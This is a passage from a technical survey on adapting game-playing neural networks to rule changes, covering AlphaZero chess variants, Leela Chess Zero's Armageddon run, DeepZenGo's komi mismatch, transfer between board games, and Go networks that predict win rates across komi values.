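| Chigorin Defence, White wins | 19.7% | 19.3% | 39.3% | 72.0% |
| Dutch Defence, White wins | 21.8% | 28.2% | 33.9% | 13.9% |
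| King's Gambit, Black wins | 23.4% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 38.1% |

Tomašev and colleagues concluded that sideways pawn moves seem to refute the Chigorin Defence. More surprisingly, the stalemate rule helped Black in the King's Gambit by almost ten percentage points, more than the Torpedo rule did. A change of win condition that has little effect on the average game can thus matter a lot when one side is already worse. But the networks always played their top move in these games, which differed only because of small timing differences within the search. The percentages therefore reflect a few main lines more than each opening as a whole.

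### Why the networks' strength is unknown

Tomašev and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's learning method needs no adjustment for small rule changes. A programmer edits the rule code, restarts training with the same settings and gets a network whose games a former world champion considers worth studying. This result doesn't show that a network's trained weights will work under different rules. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same network design can learn chess or Go, but a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

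Tomašev and colleagues had no established opponents to test the variant networks against, but they thought it reasonable to assume similar strength because most of the rule changes were minor. They also thought it reasonable to expect some networks to improve with settings suited to game length and the number of legal moves. Silver and colleagues had made one such adjustment between chess, shogi and Go by scaling the random noise in self-play to the typical number of legal moves.

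Unequal strength would also affect the draw rates. If the Torpedo network made more mistakes than the classical one, fewer of its games would end in draws even if the rules were no less drawish. All ten versions had more draws with more thinking time, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some versions may be harder to play. In a fast No-castling tournament between human players in Chennai in 2020, 89% of games had a winner, compared with 16% of the No-castling network's games at one second per move and 3% at one minute.

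The study also can't show how much each network had to relearn. All ten learned from scratch that a queen is worth more than a rook, and nobody measured how much of this knowledge could have been reused from the classical network. Measuring it would require having the classical network play a variant with edited rule code, or training a variant network from the classical weights.

### Leela Chess Zero's Armageddon network

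Armageddon chess, a tie-break format, counts a draw as a loss for White. The legal moves stay the same, but far more results change than when only stalemate becomes a win. White usually gets more time to compensate for the draw rule.

The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) trained a network for Armageddon chess in a test run called T71.5. Their list of networks describes it as trained from scratch. In a later post, they reported that the Armageddon results suffered because White's chances of winning from the starting position were too slim when strong modern engines played each other.

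In the classical chess games of Tomašev and colleagues, White won 7.7% at one second per move and 1.8% at one minute. If draws counted as losses for White and the players didn't change their style, White's average result at one minute would be 0.018 − 0.982 = −0.964. A value output that returned −0.964 for every position with White to move would have a small average error without having learned anything about chess, and it would barely help White's search choose between moves. Training games are noisier and White would take more risks, so the imbalance during T71.5 was probably smaller, but the problem is the same.

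The network may have correctly learned that White nearly always fails, so the disappointing result doesn't show that a network can't learn the new win condition. Self-play between equal opponents produces poor training data for a game that one side almost always wins, and the rule change didn't include the extra time that balances Armageddon between humans. Lc0 gives no match scores for the run, so it is impossible to tell how much of the weakness came from training and how much from the game itself.

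The project also had a way to play Armageddon without retraining. Since 2019 its networks have predicted the probabilities of a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L). The search normally values a position at W − L, but for White in Armageddon it can use W − D − L. If W is 0.2, D is 0.7 and L is 0.1, the value falls from 0.1 to −0.6. This setting affected the choice of openings less than the developers had hoped. The probabilities still come from games in which neither player had to avoid a draw, so this method has the same weakness as converting a margin distribution to a new komi in Go.

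A related run, T71.4, trained from scratch on Fischer Random chess (also called Chess960), where the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order. In *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, a forum thread from April 2020, one tester found an early Chess960 network weak and used an ordinary chess network as the baseline. Another participant objected that the new network had trained for only a day. Comparisons between new and old networks depend heavily on how much training each has had.

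### What a full training run costs

Generating the games takes most of the computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to play AlphaZero's training games, but only 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's chess training at about 44 million games, and *Search-contempt* (2025) estimates that generating the games for such a program costs millions of dollars. According to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the variant networks used the same hardware and configuration as the original program, so the study required ten large training runs.

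*Chessformer* (2026), a study of network designs for chess, avoids the computation needed to generate games by training on stored games from an earlier Leela Chess Zero run. This method can't be used for a new rule until someone has generated strong games under it.

Training also takes much less computation than it used to. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess network from random weights in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run generated 3.25 million games, about a fourteenth of AlphaZero's 44 million. With 100,000 simulations per move, the program reached a rating of 3,251 against fixed settings of the engine Stockfish 13. Without search, it reached about 1,700. These ratings have their own scale, so they don't show whether the program matched AlphaZero.

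At that rate, training ten networks for ten versions of chess would take 25 days on one machine. But Braun reached that speed by tuning the whole process for ordinary chess, and a new game may need different settings. For example, a method based on KataGo's mix of fast and full searches works well in Go, where games are long and each result takes a lot of computation, but it didn't help in chess, where games are shorter. Braun also considered tuning the chess settings on small Go boards, which would have taken less computation, but decided that little would carry over. The same settings would probably work for Stalemate=win, which is close to ordinary chess, but might not work for Pawn-sideways.

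Even small training runs add up when a rule can take many values. Training a separate network for every half-point of komi from 0.5 to 20 would take 40 runs, which is why KataGo covers many rules and komi values in a single run. For a single new rule, the more obvious way to reduce training is to start from the old network's weights.

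## Reusing trained weights in a changed game

A developer can test a trained network in the changed game without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. If the network plays badly, the developer can fine-tune it by continuing its training under the new rules. Fine-tuning should take less computation than training from scratch if most of the old knowledge still applies, but the old weights can also hinder learning.

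### DeepZenGo's loss at the wrong komi

The Go program DeepZenGo, by Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, had an unplanned zero-shot test in March 2017, when it played three leading professionals in the World Go Championship under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. Its value network was trained on games under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. According to the results page *World Go Championship 2017*, Mi Yuting played Black in the first round and DeepZenGo resigned after 283 moves.

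In *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, a mailing-list thread among Go programmers, Morawiecki (2017) reported that Zen had estimated its chance of winning at 84% in the endgame, when it was already two or three points behind. Kato replied that the developers knew about the mismatch but had put off correcting it, which was "not so easy", because they expected it to matter only rarely.

The network's komi gave White one point too many. The network had also learned area counting, whereas Japanese rules count territory, and no area komi corrects exactly for the difference. Suppose Black finishes 7 points ahead by area. By territory, Black leads by 7 if both sides placed the same number of stones, but by 6 if Black placed one more. With a komi of 6.5, Black wins the first game and loses the second. A network trained on area counting would treat both games as wins for Black at 6.5 and as losses at 7.5. Bill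 Spight, a contributor to the forum thread *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017* (2017), suggested training with a komi of 7, so that these games would count as ties.

Wu and colleagues cite the loss to Mi Yuting as a case where the one-point difference in komi mattered, but the reported score suggests that something else went wrong too. Spectators judged White to be two or three points behind, which at a komi of 6.5 means 2.5 points. A komi of 7.5 would reduce this to 1.5, and area counting usually changes the margin by no more than a point. White would therefore still have been at least half a point behind under the rules the network had learned, and an accurate network would have predicted a loss. Either the network also misjudged the position or the spectators misjudged the score.

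As a workaround for the next day's game, the developers set the komi to 5.5 in the program's rollouts to offset the network's 7.5. If Black's win rate is 58% at a komi of 5.5 and 42% at 7.5, the average is 50%, which is about right for a komi of 6.5 as long as the win rate changes smoothly with komi, as it does early in the game.

The workaround removes the network's bias towards White for most of the game, but the average is less reliable near the end of very close games. Suppose one move guarantees Black a 7-point lead and another a 6-point lead. Black wins with either lead at a komi of 5.5 and loses with either at 7.5, so if the rollouts and the network are exact and equally weighted, both moves average 0.5. At the real komi of 6.5, though, only the 7-point lead wins. With rollouts at 6.5, the averages would be 0.5 and 0, which ranks the moves correctly.

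Kato thought the new setting worked, but DeepZenGo lost that game too, to Park Junghwan. He attributed the loss to misjudged stones rather than komi. The program had treated three black stones as dead although White couldn't capture them, and its value network later mistook some doomed white stones for a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. In the last round, DeepZenGo beat Iyama Yuta with a lead of about ten points, so a one-point correction hardly mattered there either.

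These games show that a strong program can enter a tournament with an outdated value network and be badly overconfident, but not how much of the overconfidence came from komi. Measuring that would require playing out many close endings with both the right and the wrong network. When Wu and colleagues tried this on 2,630 other games that Black had won by half a point, the version using predictions for the right komi won only 51.5% of the time, partly because rollouts already corrected most of the error. In *DeepZenGo thread* (2017), another forum discussion, a user reported a clearer case from that October, an online game that the program lost by half a point under Japanese rules but would have won under Chinese rules.

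Morawiecki asked whether a proper correction would mean retraining the value network from scratch. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, another Go programmer, replied that training took only two to four weeks of unattended computation, and that the hard part was getting games at other komi values. Another participant suggested rescoring the existing self-play games, since the policy network that played them ignored komi anyway. Pascutto objected that a player should choose different moves when half a point behind than when half a point ahead. Rescored games would have correct results, but their moves would not suit the new komi. Converting a margin distribution to a new komi has the same weakness.

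### Legal moves and good moves in strange chess positions

A new komi changes the win condition but leaves the board looking ordinary. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied nearly the opposite case, in which the positions are strange but the goal is usually the same.

Their network is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million weights. It reads a chess position as a line of text and gives every move a probability. It has no value output and plays without search, so it is in effect only a policy network. It learned from roughly 525 million positions, each labeled with the move that Stockfish 16 rated best.

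Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed all positions in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise in ordinary chess only after a pawn promotes. They tested the network on the kinds of position they had removed, on the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, and on artificial positions with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks. They didn't block illegal moves, so they could measure separately how often the network chose a legal move and how often it chose a good one.

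| Test positions | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Games with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
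| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network nearly always moved legally. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all involving pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their own king from check. But with many knights and rooks on the board, it no longer played well and almost never found Stockfish's move.

The puzzle results make the network look better than ordinary games would, because Lichess, the chess website that supplied the puzzles, selects positions with one clearly best move. In an ordinary game with three queens on the board, several moves might win, so disagreeing with Stockfish isn't always a mistake. The Chess960 figures can also mislead. The network chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves 88.8% of the time, but these positions have at most 20 legal moves, and neither program ever moved a pawn one square, which left about 12 candidates.

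An AlphaZero-style program removes illegal moves with ordinary code, so for such a program only the figures on move quality matter.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network played 100 games against each of five weakened settings of Stockfish. In Horde, it instead faced Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports chess variants. The network also played people and other programs on Lichess.

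| Game | Legal moves | Place among six players | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

In Chess960 the network fell to fifth place against Stockfish, but its Lichess rating hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position, while people rely on memorised openings and lose strength along with the network. A rating only measures players relative to each other, so it may not reflect a loss of skill that they all share.

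In Horde the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues find it notable that the network did better as Black, the side with the new goal. However, all five settings of Fairy-Stockfish also did better as Black, which won 58% of all games in the tournament. The weakest setting won 40 games as White and 93 as Black, a much larger difference than the network's.

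Horde is therefore a poor test of a changed goal. Both sides play from a very strange position, and only Black has a new goal. The network also receives no information that the goal has changed. As Black, it chooses moves that would be good in ordinary chess, where capturing material usually helps, and capturing happens to help in Horde too. A variant that changes only the goal and keeps the positions ordinary would be more informative. In three-check chess, for example, the pieces start and move as usual, but a player can also win by giving check three times.

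### Copying a network from one board game to another

A whole network can't always be moved to another game unchanged. AlphaZero's shogi network, for example, couldn't accept a Go position, because its input and output layers fit a smaller board with different pieces. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to transfer networks despite such differences and tests it on dozens of pairs of games.

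The networks used convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every point of the board, so the weights fit a board of any size. For the value output, the networks also used global pooling, which condenses a board of any size into a fixed-size set of numbers. The games came from Ludii, a library of more than 500 board games that describes positions and moves in a consistent format.

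The network receives a position as a stack of grids called channels, such as one that marks Player 1's stones and another that marks the last move. Soemers and colleagues paired the channels that hold the same kind of information in both games and copied the first layer's weights for each pair. If the new game had a channel that the old one lacked, they set its weights to random values, or to zero if they weren't going to train the network further. If the old game had a channel that the new one lacked, they dropped its weights. When a game had several kinds of piece, they paired pieces by name or, if no names matched, by how similar their written rules were. They copied the middle layers unchanged.

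Soemers and colleagues paired the output channels for moves in the same way. In games such as Hex and Go, where players only place stones, one channel covers all placements. Games with moving pieces have 49 channels for different distances and directions. To go from a placing game to a moving game, they copied the placement weights to all the movement channels. From a moving game to a placing game, almost nothing about moves transferred.

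This pairing does not use the game's rules. If two versions of a game differ only in their win condition, every channel has an exact partner, so the copied network is identical to the old one. Its value output still predicts the winner under the old win condition.

Soemers and colleagues trained each network for 20 hours on eight graphics processors and 80 processor cores. For the zero-shot tests, the old network played the new game 300 times against a network trained on that game, with both running 800 simulations per move. The researchers then trained the old network on the new game for another 20 hours and tested it again. A result near 50% after this fine-tuning means the old weights neither helped nor hurt.

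### Results with the same goal on a different board

Some networks transferred well between board sizes. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. A network trained on an 11 × 11 board won every game on 13 × 13 and 19 × 19 boards against networks trained on those sizes.

The networks trained on larger boards were at a disadvantage because their games took longer, so they completed fewer rounds of training in 20 hours. When moved to the 11 × 11 board, the 13 × 13 and 19 × 19 networks lost every game. The experiment still shows that what a network learns about connecting stones can be useful on a board size it was not trained on, as long as the goal is the same.

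How well a network plays after a change of board also depends on the game. In Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece across the board, a network from an 8 × 8 board won 77% of games on a 10 × 10 board without further training. When the squares became hexagons, none of the networks trained on square boards won more than 3% of games. After 20 hours of fine-tuning, the networks won about 50% of games or more in seven of the nine pairings of a square board with a hexagonal one.

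### Results with a changed win condition

The games in each of the following pairs have the same board and legal moves and differ only in the win condition. In Misère Hex, the player who connects their sides loses. In Broken Line, players try to make a diagonal row of a given length. Diagonal Hex is Hex, except that only stones diagonal to each other count as connected.

| Old game | New game | Zero-shot wins | Wins after fine-tuning |
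|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11 × 11 | Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 98.3% |
| Misère Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 45.3% |
| Broken Line, rows of 3 | Broken Line, rows of 4 | 5.7% | 46.7% |
| Broken Line, rows of 4 | Broken Line, rows of 3 | 19.3% | 50.0% |
| Broken Line, rows of 5 | Broken Line, rows of 6 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Broken Line, rows of 6 | Broken Line, rows of 5 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 6.3% |
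| Diagonal Hex, 13 × 13 | Hex, 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |

The Hex network fails completely at Misère Hex because its value output is high when a player is close to connecting, and connecting now loses. The search therefore favors positions that it should avoid. The edited rule code corrects this only when the search reaches the end of the game.

In this special case, a programmer could try reversing the sign of the value output, v. If both players continued as before, every win would become a loss, so the correct value would be −v. But the policy output would still give high probability to connecting moves, and the reversed values would still be estimates for games in which both players were trying to connect. Soemers and colleagues tested only the unaltered network, so it is unclear how much reversing the sign would have helped.

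After fine-tuning on Misère Hex, a network trained on Hex won 98.3% of games against one trained on Misère Hex from scratch. Its earlier training in making connections apparently helped it avoid them. Fine-tuning from Misère Hex to Hex brought no such benefit, with a score of 45.3%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Misère Hex may be harder to learn from scratch, in which case the 98.3% is partly due to a weak opponent.

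In Broken Line, changing the required row from five to six, or from six to five, made almost no difference even without further training. This may be weak evidence about transfer, because the percentages imply that a draw counted as half a win, and most games between competent networks would end in draws if good defence can prevent such long rows.

### When the old weights did harm

After 20 hours of fine-tuning, several networks were still much worse than the ones trained from scratch. Researchers call this negative transfer. It was most common in transfers from Diagonal Hex to Hex, where the 13 × 13 network lost every game on the same size of board. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connection may be too different, or that the value output may have learned the wrong mix of results, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex.

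Another case combined a reversed win condition with a smaller board. The 19 × 19 Hex network scored only 3.3% in 11 × 11 Misère Hex after fine-tuning. It was already weak, having lost at least 91% of its games on its own board to networks from smaller boards. But it reached 44.7% after further training on ordinary 11 × 11 Hex, so further training apparently made up for the weak start only when the goal stayed the same.

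Self-play may explain such failures. A fine-tuned network generates its own training games, and if the old policy output gives certain moves a high probability, those games may cover too few of the positions that matter under the new rule. To test a remedy, Soemers and colleagues reset the final layers before the policy and value outputs to random weights and repeated the fine-tuning. They saw few major changes overall. With the reset, the 11 × 11 Hex network scored 93.0% in Misère Hex, down from 98.3% without it, and the 19 × 19 network scored 0.7%, down from 3.3%.

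The 19 × 19 result suggests that the old win condition, or at least the habits that came with it, can shape the network's earlier layers as well as the last step from its features to its value. If only that last step had been affected, resetting it should have removed the problem. But in the opposite direction, from Misère Hex to 19 × 19 Hex, the reset raised the score from 21.7% to 84.0%.

Chance may explain part of such differences. Soemers and colleagues ran a second set of transfers between different games, in which they adjusted the networks to equal width. The Hex and Diagonal Hex networks already had the same number of weights (222,464), so apparently they needed no adjustment and the second set repeated the first for this pair.

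| Diagonal Hex to Hex, after fine-tuning | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 51.0% | 50.7% |
| 9 × 9 | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 6.3% | 42.3% |
| 13 × 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 19 × 19 | 45.3% | 10.7% |

On the 11 × 11 and 19 × 19 boards, the two runs differ by about 35 percentage points. A single run is therefore not enough to tell whether a transfer helps or harms, unless the effect is very large or recurs in another run. The 13 × 13 failure occurred twice, and both versions of the transfer from 11 × 11 Hex to Misère Hex were highly successful.

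### Whether fine-tuning saves computation

The fine-tuned networks had 40 hours of training in total, while their opponents had 20. This is still the right comparison for a developer who already has the old network and is choosing whether to use the next 20 hours to fine-tune it or to train a new one. But it can't show that learning Hex first is a good way to learn Misère Hex, since 40 hours of training on Misère Hex alone might work better. The cases where reusing the old weights did harm are also more striking, because those networks lost despite having had twice as much training.

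Twenty hours was also too short for some of the larger games, such as shogi. A network trained on Minishogi, which uses a 5 × 5 board, won 97% of its games against the shogi network without any training in shogi. This is not good evidence of excellent transfer, because a network trained on Hasami Shogi also won 52.7%. Hasami Shogi has only one kind of piece per player, whereas shogi has 14, so its network had learned almost nothing about how to use shogi pieces. The shogi network must have been very weak to lose about half its games to it.

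Fine-tuning usually helped when networks were transferred between different games with related goals, but these results have the same limitation. Soemers and colleagues tried six games in which players make rows of stones. Without further training, most networks won almost no games outside their own. One exception was a network from Gomoku, where the goal is five in a row. It won 36.7% of games in Connect6, where players need six in a row and place two stones per turn, and 95.0% after fine-tuning. No transfer among these six games did serious harm. Connect6 uses a 19 × 19 board, so its own network had probably finished less training in 20 hours than the Gomoku network had on a 9 × 9 board.

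None of these experiments started from a network as strong as AlphaZero's. A longer-trained network might be easier to retrain because it has learned more that is worth keeping, or harder because its evaluations are more fixed. Leela Chess Zero's developers have fine-tuned much stronger networks for games at piece odds, but the win condition in those games stays the same.

### Starting from human games instead

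Developers of engines for chess variants have often started with human games instead. Czech (2021) announced MultiAra in *CrazyAra, ClassicAra, MultiAra 0.9.5 release*. The program has networks for eight kinds of chess on Lichess, including Horde and three-check. The networks first learned from human games played on the site between 2013 and 2020, and all except the Chess960 network then improved through self-play.

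This approach can take fairly little computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, Czech (2019) used it for a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. After learning from human games, the network played a million games against itself in 18 days on three graphics processors. It then beat a version of Stockfish for chess variants in a 100-game match, with 61 wins, 36 losses and 3 draws.

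The human games give the network a reasonable policy and results under the correct win condition from the start, so it has nothing to unlearn from the old one. But this works only for variants that many people already play. A newly invented win condition has no such games, so a developer has to choose between the old network's weights and random ones.

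## Go networks that output a win rate for every komi

Developers can prepare for a change of komi better than for a newly invented win condition, because they know the possible values before training starts. They can train one network to predict the winner at all of them, so they don't have to retrain it when the komi changes. Two research groups built such Go networks between 2017 and 2019. One gave its network 41 outputs, and the other described the win rate at every komi with a curve.

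### The multi-labelled value network

Wu and colleagues replaced the single output of AlphaGo's value network with 41, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5 in steps of one point. They call the result a multi-labelled value network, because each training position has 41 labels.

All 41 labels come from the final margin of one game, so the extra outputs didn't require extra games. If Black finishes n points ahead on the board, the label is +1 for every komi below n, where Black would have won, and −1 for every komi above n, where Black would have lost. The labels require an exact margin, so the self-play games had to continue until every point on the board had a settled owner, even if the winner was clear much earlier. A policy network played 30 million of these games in about three weeks on four graphics processors.

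In one of their examples, Black went on to finish 3 points ahead. The network, which saw only the unfinished position, gave these win rates:

| Komi | Label | Black's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1 | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | +1 | 67.9% |
| 1.5 | +1 | 60.0% |
| 2.5 | +1 | 59.9% |
| 3.5 | −1 | 51.2% |
| 4.5 | −1 | 51.1% |
| 5.5 | −1 | 42.4% |
| 6.5 | −1 | 42.4% |
| 7.5 | −1 | 34.0% |
| 8.5 | −1 | 33.9% |

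The labels switch abruptly at 3, but the predictions fall gradually, because similar positions in other games led to other margins.

Under area counting, the win rates also come in nearly equal pairs. A Go board has 361 points, so if each of them belongs to one side, the difference between the two totals is odd. The margin can be even only when a seki leaves an odd number of points without an owner, which happened in 1.5% of the self-play games. Komi of 1.5 and 2.5 therefore almost always give the same winner, because the result differs only when Black leads by exactly 2 points. In this example, raising komi from 5.5 to 6.5 barely changes Black's win rate, while raising it from 6.5 to 7.5 lowers it by 8 percentage points.

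Some versions of the network had a second kind of output, board evaluation, which predicts the probability that Black will own each point at the end of the game.

### Accuracy at different komi values

Wu and colleagues measured error as half the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, on three sets of 10,000 games from the KGS server. At the usual komi of 7.5, the error was 0.354 for an ordinary value network and 0.346 for the multi-labelled one. Training on other komi values as well made the network slightly more accurate at 7.5.

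The difference was clearer in play. In 500 games at one second per move, the program with the 41-output multi-labelled network won 60.4% against the same program with the ordinary network. With board evaluation added as well, it won 67.6%. The paper emphasises the higher figure, but that figure reflects both additions. The version with both won only 52.8% against the version with the multi-labelled network alone, a lead within the margin of error.

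At a komi of 6.5, the multi-labelled network was only slightly more accurate than a network trained for 7.5, since the extra point rarely changes the winner. At 0.5 it was worse early on, with an error of about 0.6 on the empty board compared with 0.5, because White was usually the stronger player in those games. A network that predicts an even game has a value of 0, which is always exactly 1 away from the result, so its error is 0.5. The multi-labelled network's 63% for Black is a value of 0.26, and Black won only 39.88% of the games, so its error was

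½ × (0.3988 × 0.74² + 0.6012 × 1.26²) ≈ 0.59

The assumption of equal players is therefore enough to explain the whole gap.

The 41 outputs also give an estimate of the final margin, which is the komi where Black's win rate crosses 50%. In the example, it crosses between 4.5 and 5.5, so the predicted margin is 5 points, 2 more than the actual one. In KGS games at a komi of 7.5, the estimate was within 2 points of the final margin about 20% of the time at the start and 75% near the end, when it was exactly right in 32% of games. Some of the misses come from human mistakes and from the server's use of Japanese rules, which can shift the margin by a point.

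Wu and colleagues replayed 2,630 half-point games with the right and the wrong komi, but the programs played only the last ten moves. Rollouts can rank moves almost unaided that late in a game, so the small advantage of the right komi gives little idea of how much the wrong komi would hurt a program without rollouts, such as AlphaZero.

### Dynamic komi and handicap stones

In a handicap game, White starts so far behind that nearly every move has the same poor win rate. Dynamic komi restores the differences between moves by giving White more points during the search than it really receives. Programs that relied on rollouts had used this method for years, but a value network with one output can't adjust its win rate to the changed komi.

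With 41 outputs it can. After each search, the method of Wu and colleagues sets the komi for the next one as follows:

1. For every komi, average the win rates from the network and from the rollouts.
2. If Black's win rate at the real komi is between 45% and 55%, keep the real komi.
3. Otherwise, find the nearest komi that would bring Black's win rate down to 55% or up to 45%.
4. Move only part of the way from the real komi to that one. The fraction is 1 / (1 + exp(8 × (i/361 − 0.45))), where i is the number of the move.

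The fraction falls from 0.97 at the start of the game to 0.80 at move 100 and 0.13 at move 250. Toward the end of the game, the win rates become more reliable and the program needs to aim at the real target.

In the example position, Black's win rate at the real komi of 7.5 is 34%. If the rollout win rates match the network's, the nearest komi that gives Black at least 45% is 4.5. At move 100 the program would therefore search with a komi of 7.5 − 0.80 × 3 = 5.1.

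Wu and colleagues tested this with their program CGI, which played White against an early version of itself that had entered a computer Go tournament. Each figure comes from 250 games at one second per move and a komi of 0.5. They stopped at four handicap stones because one stone is worth about 7 points and the network's outputs end at a komi of 27.5. The older method in the table, which Petr Baudiš tested in 2011, sets the komi from the average score of the rollouts.

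| Network | Dynamic komi | 1 stone | 2 stones | 3 stones | 4 stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-labelled | None | 74.0% | 50.0% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Multi-labelled | New method | 80.0% | 57.2% | 41.6% | 18.4% |
| Multi-labelled | Older method | 76.0% | 58.0% | 38.0% | 22.0% |
| Single komi | New method | 73.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 10.4% |
| Single komi | Older method | 75.6% | 52.0% | 33.2% | 10.4% |

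With the multi-labelled network, the new method raised White's share of wins by 8 percentage points on average. Each figure has a margin of error of four to six points, so the gains at one and two stones could be due to chance, but those at three and four stones probably aren't. The older method did about as well, which suggests that having win rates for other komi values matters more than exactly how the method chooses the komi.

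The results for the single-komi network support this. Dynamic komi could change only its rollouts, while its value network still predicted results at a komi of 7.5. Playing White with dynamic komi, it won about as often as the multi-labelled network did without it. The comparison is imperfect because the paper has no handicap results for the single-komi network without dynamic komi. Since that network was weaker to start with, its gain from dynamic komi may have been larger than it appears from the table.

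### SAI's two-number curve

Morandin and colleagues took a different approach in SAI, whose name stands for Sensible Artificial Intelligence. They built it from Leela Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaGo Zero by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who also co-wrote the first SAI paper. In place of a single value, the network outputs two numbers, α and β, which give the win rate of the player to move for any number of bonus points x:

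win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's estimated lead on the board. The komi enters through x, as a bonus for White and a penalty for Black. The other number, β, sets how steeply the win rate changes around the point where the game is even. If it is Black's turn and α is 7, the curve gives:

| β | Black's win rate at komi 6.5 | Black's win rate at komi 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
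| 1 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

β should be low early in a game, because one point rarely decides the result, and about 10 at the end, when one point does.

The curve covers any komi, including those outside the range of the 41 outputs, but it has only one shape. Suppose Black will finish either 13 points ahead, with probability 0.4, or 3 points ahead, depending on the fate of a large group. Black's true win rate is then 40% at every komi between 3 and 13, and no curve of this form stays flat over that range. Separate outputs could represent the flat stretch. SAI can at best output a low β, which indicates that the score is uncertain but not which scores are likely.

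In a test position with a seki, Black was 13 points ahead, but a player who misread the seki could think the lead was 49 or 5. The average β across thirteen SAI networks was only 0.57, which indicated uncertainty. Leela Zero networks, which output only a win rate, gave estimates spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%, with nothing to indicate that the estimates were uncertain.

### Why SAI restarts games with a new komi

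Morandin and colleagues considered labelling each finished game at many komi values, as Wu and colleagues had done, but gave two reasons against it. First, they argue that such labels don't allow a network to estimate β. This seems too strong, since the win rates in Wu and colleagues' example fall gradually, and β describes how steeply they fall. Their second reason is more serious. The players in a finished game weren't trying to win at the other komi values, so those labels would be right only if self-play converged on perfect play for score.

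They therefore had SAI play new games at the other komi values:

1. The program plays a game from the empty board, with a komi drawn at random from around the value that the network considers fair.
2. Every position in that game has a small chance, 2% on the 9 × 9 board, of becoming the start of another game.
3. The new game gets a komi that makes the position even according to α. If Black leads by 20 points, for example, the komi becomes 20.5.
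4. The program plays the new game to the end, and the result at that komi becomes the label for its positions. The new game can branch as well.

A game from the empty board with a komi of 20.5 would be nearly hopeless for Black and would produce strange moves, but the branch is a fair contest. About a third of the training games on the 9 × 9 board were branches. Without them, Morandin and colleagues could not get the network to estimate both numbers correctly.

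SAI's network doesn't receive the komi as an input. Its designers reasoned that if it did, it could output any of the many pairs of α and β that give the right win rate at that one komi. But without this input, the policy output for a position is the same at every komi, so SAI adapts its play to the komi only through the values used in its search.

Morandin and colleagues first tried the method on a 7 × 7 board, where most training runs took less than a week on three personal computers. Networks from the early runs were weaker than Leela Zero on the same board, and training improved play steadily only when every position had the same chance of branching. At or near the end of the game, the later networks' estimates were typically within half a point of the true score.

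### SAI at unusual komi values on the 9 × 9 board

Two further training runs used the 9 × 9 board, the longer with about 1.5 million games. Both gave a fair komi of 7. Morandin and colleagues then had three strong networks play against copies of themselves and against a weaker SAI network that was still better than a strong amateur. The komi started at 7.5 and became progressively worse for the three networks.

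| Points against the strong network | Wins against itself | Wins against the weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 16.4% |

On such a small board, 2 points are a large handicap between equal players, but the strong networks could still give the weaker one 6 points. Handicap stones were harder for them to overcome. When Black started with two stones and the komi was 0.5, they won only one game, and they needed a komi of 10.5 for an even match.

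No network trained only at 7.5 komi played these handicap games, so the results show that SAI can win at unusual komi values, but not how much of that ability comes from the curve and how much from SAI being the stronger player.

SAI also played against people, and won all three games against the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo at a komi of 7.5. Against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, the komi became less favourable to SAI after each of its wins. SAI won as White at 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5, lost at 1.5, and then won as Black at 13.5, all without retraining between games.

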